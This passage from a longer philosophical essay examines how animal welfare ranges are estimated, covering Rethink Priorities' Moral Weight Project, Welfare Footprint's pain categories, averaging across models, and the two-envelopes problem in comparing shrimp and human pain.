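Rethink Priorities' Moral Weight Project (2021–2023) estimated the welfare ranges of farmed animals and tried to avoid depending on any one measurement of the brain. A welfare range is the difference between the best and worst welfare an animal can have at a given moment, usually given as a fraction of the human range. The project assumed hedonism, on which welfare depends only on pleasant and unpleasant experiences, so an animal's welfare range amounts to how intense those experiences can be.

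The range an animal usually experiences can be more useful than the range it could possibly experience. Rethink Priorities (2020) gives the example of pigs and chickens that could both, with great difficulty, reach −100 and +100. If pigs ordinarily range from −90 to +90 and chickens only from −10 to +10, helping pigs will usually do more good.

The researchers proceeded in four steps:

1. They made assumptions about what pleasant and unpleasant feelings are for, such as representing things as good or bad, ranking options and helping animals to learn.
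2. They listed traits that might vary with these functions.
3. They searched the scientific literature for evidence of each trait in 11 species.
4. They combined the results into a number for each species.

Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table* covers more than 90 behavioural and physiological traits, including reversal learning, the ability to stop a response that used to bring a reward and switch to another. The researchers recorded each trait as present, absent or unknown, which they acknowledge is crude for abilities that come in degrees. They treated missing data as evidence against sentience and as evidence of a larger difference from humans.

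In the project's 2023 figures, the median range is 3.1 per cent of the human one for shrimp, 5.6 for salmon, 7.1 for bees, 33.2 for chickens and 51.5 for pigs. Each figure allows for the chance that the species feels nothing and for possible differences in how fast time seems to pass. The researchers found it implausible that bees ranked above salmon, but kept the result because the estimates for the two species overlap heavily and they had no principled way to adjust it. The estimates vary widely, from 0.5 to 103 per cent for pigs. The low end comes mainly from a model based on neuron counts. The high end comes from a model in which animals suffer more because they can't reason their way out of distress, as when a pet panics while its owner packs for a trip.

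The book's figures for shrimp differ greatly between its three main models. These figures already account for the probability that shrimp are sentient.

| Model | Shrimp as share of human | Weight | Contribution to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality: all sentient animals have the same range | 40% | 10% | 4.0 points |
| Simple additive: based on the listed traits | 6.6% | 60% | 4.0 points |
| Neurophysiological: based on features of the nervous system | 0.035% | 30% | 0.01 points |

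The weighted average is about 8 per cent. The equality model has a tenth of the weight but accounts for half of this figure. If we drop that model and keep the other two in the same proportion, the average falls to 4.4 per cent. The neurophysiological model has almost a third of the weight, but the average would barely change if its estimate were a thousand times smaller, because an average of this kind depends mostly on the high estimates.

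Fischer's summary of the result, in *New Open Access Book*, is that the worst pains of many farmed animals are probably not much weaker than the worst human pains. Rethink Priorities calls the numbers placeholders and puts more trust in broader conclusions. Assuming that the animals are sentient and hedonism is true, it estimates a 65 per cent probability that humans and the vertebrates it studied are within a factor of ten of one another, and a 60 per cent probability that the invertebrates are within a factor of a hundred of those vertebrates.

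Suppose, for example, that a chicken's range is a tenth of a human's, with humans running from −50 to +50 and chickens from −5 to +5. If better housing moves a chicken from −2.5 to −1.25 for a year, it gains 1.25 points. A neutral human life and a healthy one are 50 points apart, so better housing for forty chickens for a year counts as much as one year of full human health.

### From traits to strength

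The project moves from relative to absolute intensity when it turns traits into a fraction of the human range. Suppose a person has 90 of the listed traits and a crab has 30. A simple additive model would put the crab's range at roughly a third of the person's. Now suppose that everything a second crab feels is a hundredth as strong as in the first, but it learns, chooses and guards its injuries in the same way. It has the same 30 traits, so it gets the same score. That score can't be right for both crabs, so the model has to assume that a given set of traits always goes with the same absolute intensity.

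Rethink Priorities defends the traits by arguing that each is relevant to welfare ranges under some theory of feeling or some version of hedonism. It argues that because no independent check on the estimates exists that would let it discard bad traits, it is better to include too many than too few. It also prefers not to assume a difference between species without evidence for one. This is a reasonable way to handle ignorance about which traits matter. But every trait could matter for how an animal's feelings guide it without showing how strong those feelings are, and adding more traits doesn't solve that problem.

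In the 2020 report, Schukraft replies more directly to the view that intensity is only relative. If the strength of a pain reduced to the animal's preferences, intensity ranges would be either impossible to compare between individuals or exactly equal. Schukraft rejects this reduction because it gets the explanation backwards. People prefer a bruise to a broken leg because the broken leg hurts more, but on the preference view, saying that it hurts more only expresses that preference. Like O'Sullivan and Schroer's argument about the stamped-on toe, this is a good point about two pains in one person, but it doesn't require a common scale for two animals.

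Fischer's book also argues against Višak's view that all welfare ranges are the same. But someone who thinks a pain's intensity depends on its role might find equal ranges more natural than the additive model. If the worst pain is whatever takes over an animal completely, a crab that can have such a pain matches a human, however few other traits it has. The additive model needs a theory on which richer learning and decision-making make the worst feeling worse. Setting *k* = 0.188 in the neuron formula reproduces the book's figures well, but perhaps only because animals with more neurons have more of the traits.

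### Human labels for animal pain

Welfare Footprint, a group that estimates how long farmed animals spend in pain, uses four categories of pain: annoying, hurtful, disabling and excruciating. Its researchers intend these as absolute strengths, fixed by what humans can feel. Excruciating pain is the most intense that a person might feel, for instance under severe torture. However, they categorize an animal's pain by signs such as whether it takes priority over most of what the animal would otherwise do, which indicates disabling pain.

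Critics noticed that calling a fish's pain "disabling" implies more than the fish's behavior shows. If a pain stops a fish from feeding, fleeing and mating, it outweighs the fish's other motives. The label also implies that the pain is as strong as one that would stop a person from working or talking. But a fish whose feelings were all faint would behave the same way, and its pain would get the same label.

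The researchers replied that the tension is real and exists because nobody can measure another being's feelings directly. They use the human scale because people have direct access only to their own pain. They said the signs are provisional and someone who knows the species has to interpret them. They agreed that behaviour alone is not enough, and said they also use evidence from the nervous system, the type and dose of drug that relieves the pain, and evolutionary reasoning.

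Using several kinds of evidence helps only if at least one of them depends on the absolute strength of feelings, and the drug dose probably doesn't. Suppose a dog stops limping when its pain falls below its pleasure in walking, and a dose that halves the pain is enough. If a second dog feels both the pain and the pleasure a hundredth as strongly, the same dose stops its limp too. Evidence from the nervous system is more promising, but researchers still need to know how much feeling a given signal produces.

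Welfare Footprint's *Frequently asked questions* describes an optional step in the method that adjusts for differences between species in how much they can feel and how fast time seems to pass. It makes sense for this step to be optional. A farmer choosing between two kinds of cage for the same hens can compare hours in each category without it, because the hens' scale is the same in both cages. A charity choosing between hens and shrimp needs the adjustment, and the human labels can't replace it.

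### Equal ranges as a starting point

A charity with money for either hens or shrimp has to choose, even if nobody knows how their pains compare in intensity. One proposal is to start by assuming that sentient animals have the same range of welfare. No accepted theory explains how neurons produce welfare, so confidence that small brains produce weak feelings looks unjustified. A shrimp's tiny brain might be evidence that it feels nothing, without being much evidence that it feels only faintly. On this view, someone who thinks shrimp have a 40 per cent chance of being sentient should give serious weight to the possibility that they suffer as intensely as people do.

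This relies on a principle of indifference, which treats possibilities alike when there is no reason to favour one, but the principle doesn't settle what to treat alike. Giving each animal the same range favours small animals, while giving each neuron the same share of feeling favours large ones, and ignorance gives no reason to prefer either rule. It may be more honest to place the shrimp's range somewhere between zero and about the human level, without assigning a single figure, but then many choices between species have no answer.

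Another proposal is to average across models, as Fischer's book does. If one credible model predicts a substantial range, the average will be substantial too. For example, if a model with a weight of 10 per cent puts the range at 10 per cent of the human one, the average will be at least 1 per cent of the human range, whatever the other models predict.

The weights may mean very little. Suppose someone asks seven-year-olds how gravity depends on distance and lets them choose between exponents of −2, −20 and −200. If 60 per cent choose −2, which is right, and 20 per cent choose each of the others, the average is −45.2, which is absurd. Physicists know to ignore that average because they have measured gravity. For feelings, the people who assign the weights may know as little as the children, and there are no measurements to correct them.

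One response is to give less weight to models with larger predictions, so that a model on which a shrimp's range of pain equals a human's gets far less weight than one on which it is a billionth as large. This stops high estimates from dominating, but it amounts to assuming from the start that shrimp hardly matter. It also depends on expressing a shrimp's pain as a fraction of a human's. If human pain is instead expressed as a multiple of a shrimp's, the same policy gives less weight to the models on which humans feel vastly more.

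### The two-envelopes problem

This problem arises whenever you average over an uncertain ratio. In the original puzzle, one envelope contains twice as much money as another, and you pick one at random. If yours contains £10, it seems that the other is equally likely to contain £20 or £5, for an average of £12.50, so you should swap. But by the same reasoning, you should also swap if you had picked the other envelope.

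Suppose two theories about shrimp pain each have a probability of one half. On the first, a shrimp's worst pain is as strong as a human's. On the second, a human's worst pain is a hundred times as strong as a shrimp's.

| | Shrimp's pain, with human pain = 1 | Human's pain, with shrimp pain = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First theory | 1 | 1 |
| Second theory | 0.01 | 100 |
| Average | 0.505 | 50.5 |

A charity can spare either ten shrimp or one person from their worst pain. In human units, the ten shrimp count for 5.05 and the person for 1, so the charity should help the shrimp. In shrimp units, the person counts for 50.5 and the ten shrimp for 10, so it should help the person. Both calculations use the same probabilities, and neither contains an arithmetic mistake.

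The two calculations differ in which pain they hold fixed when the theory changes. The first assumes that human pain is equally strong on both theories and only the shrimp's varies. The second assumes the reverse. But both pains might vary. If both have an absolute strength of 10 on the first theory, while on the second the human's is 100 and the shrimp's is 1, the averages are 55 for the human and 5.5 for the shrimp, and sparing ten shrimp is as good as sparing one person.

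The usual defence of fixing human pain is that people know it from their own case. Every theory of pain has to account for the same toothache, while the theories differ over what a shrimp feels. This is a better reason than convenience, and fixing human pain favours the shrimp in this example. But if absolute intensity is real, knowing how a toothache feels doesn't place it on a scale that covers all beings, as the overnight doubling showed, so the two theories could still assign it different strengths. A shrimp that could reason would have equally good grounds for fixing its own pain, and would reach the opposite conclusion from the same probabilities.

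A charity could avoid averaging by dividing its budget between the theories. With equal weights, half the money would go to the shrimp, which the first theory favours, and half to the person, whom the second favours. The choice of unit makes no difference, because each theory compares the two only by its own ratio. But the split still depends on the weights, and it does not account for how much is at stake on each theory. Here the stakes happen to look balanced, because the first theory favours the shrimp by ten to one and the second favours the person by ten to one. If the charity could help a thousand shrimp for the price of helping one person, both theories would favour the shrimp, and the charity would not need to know which was true.
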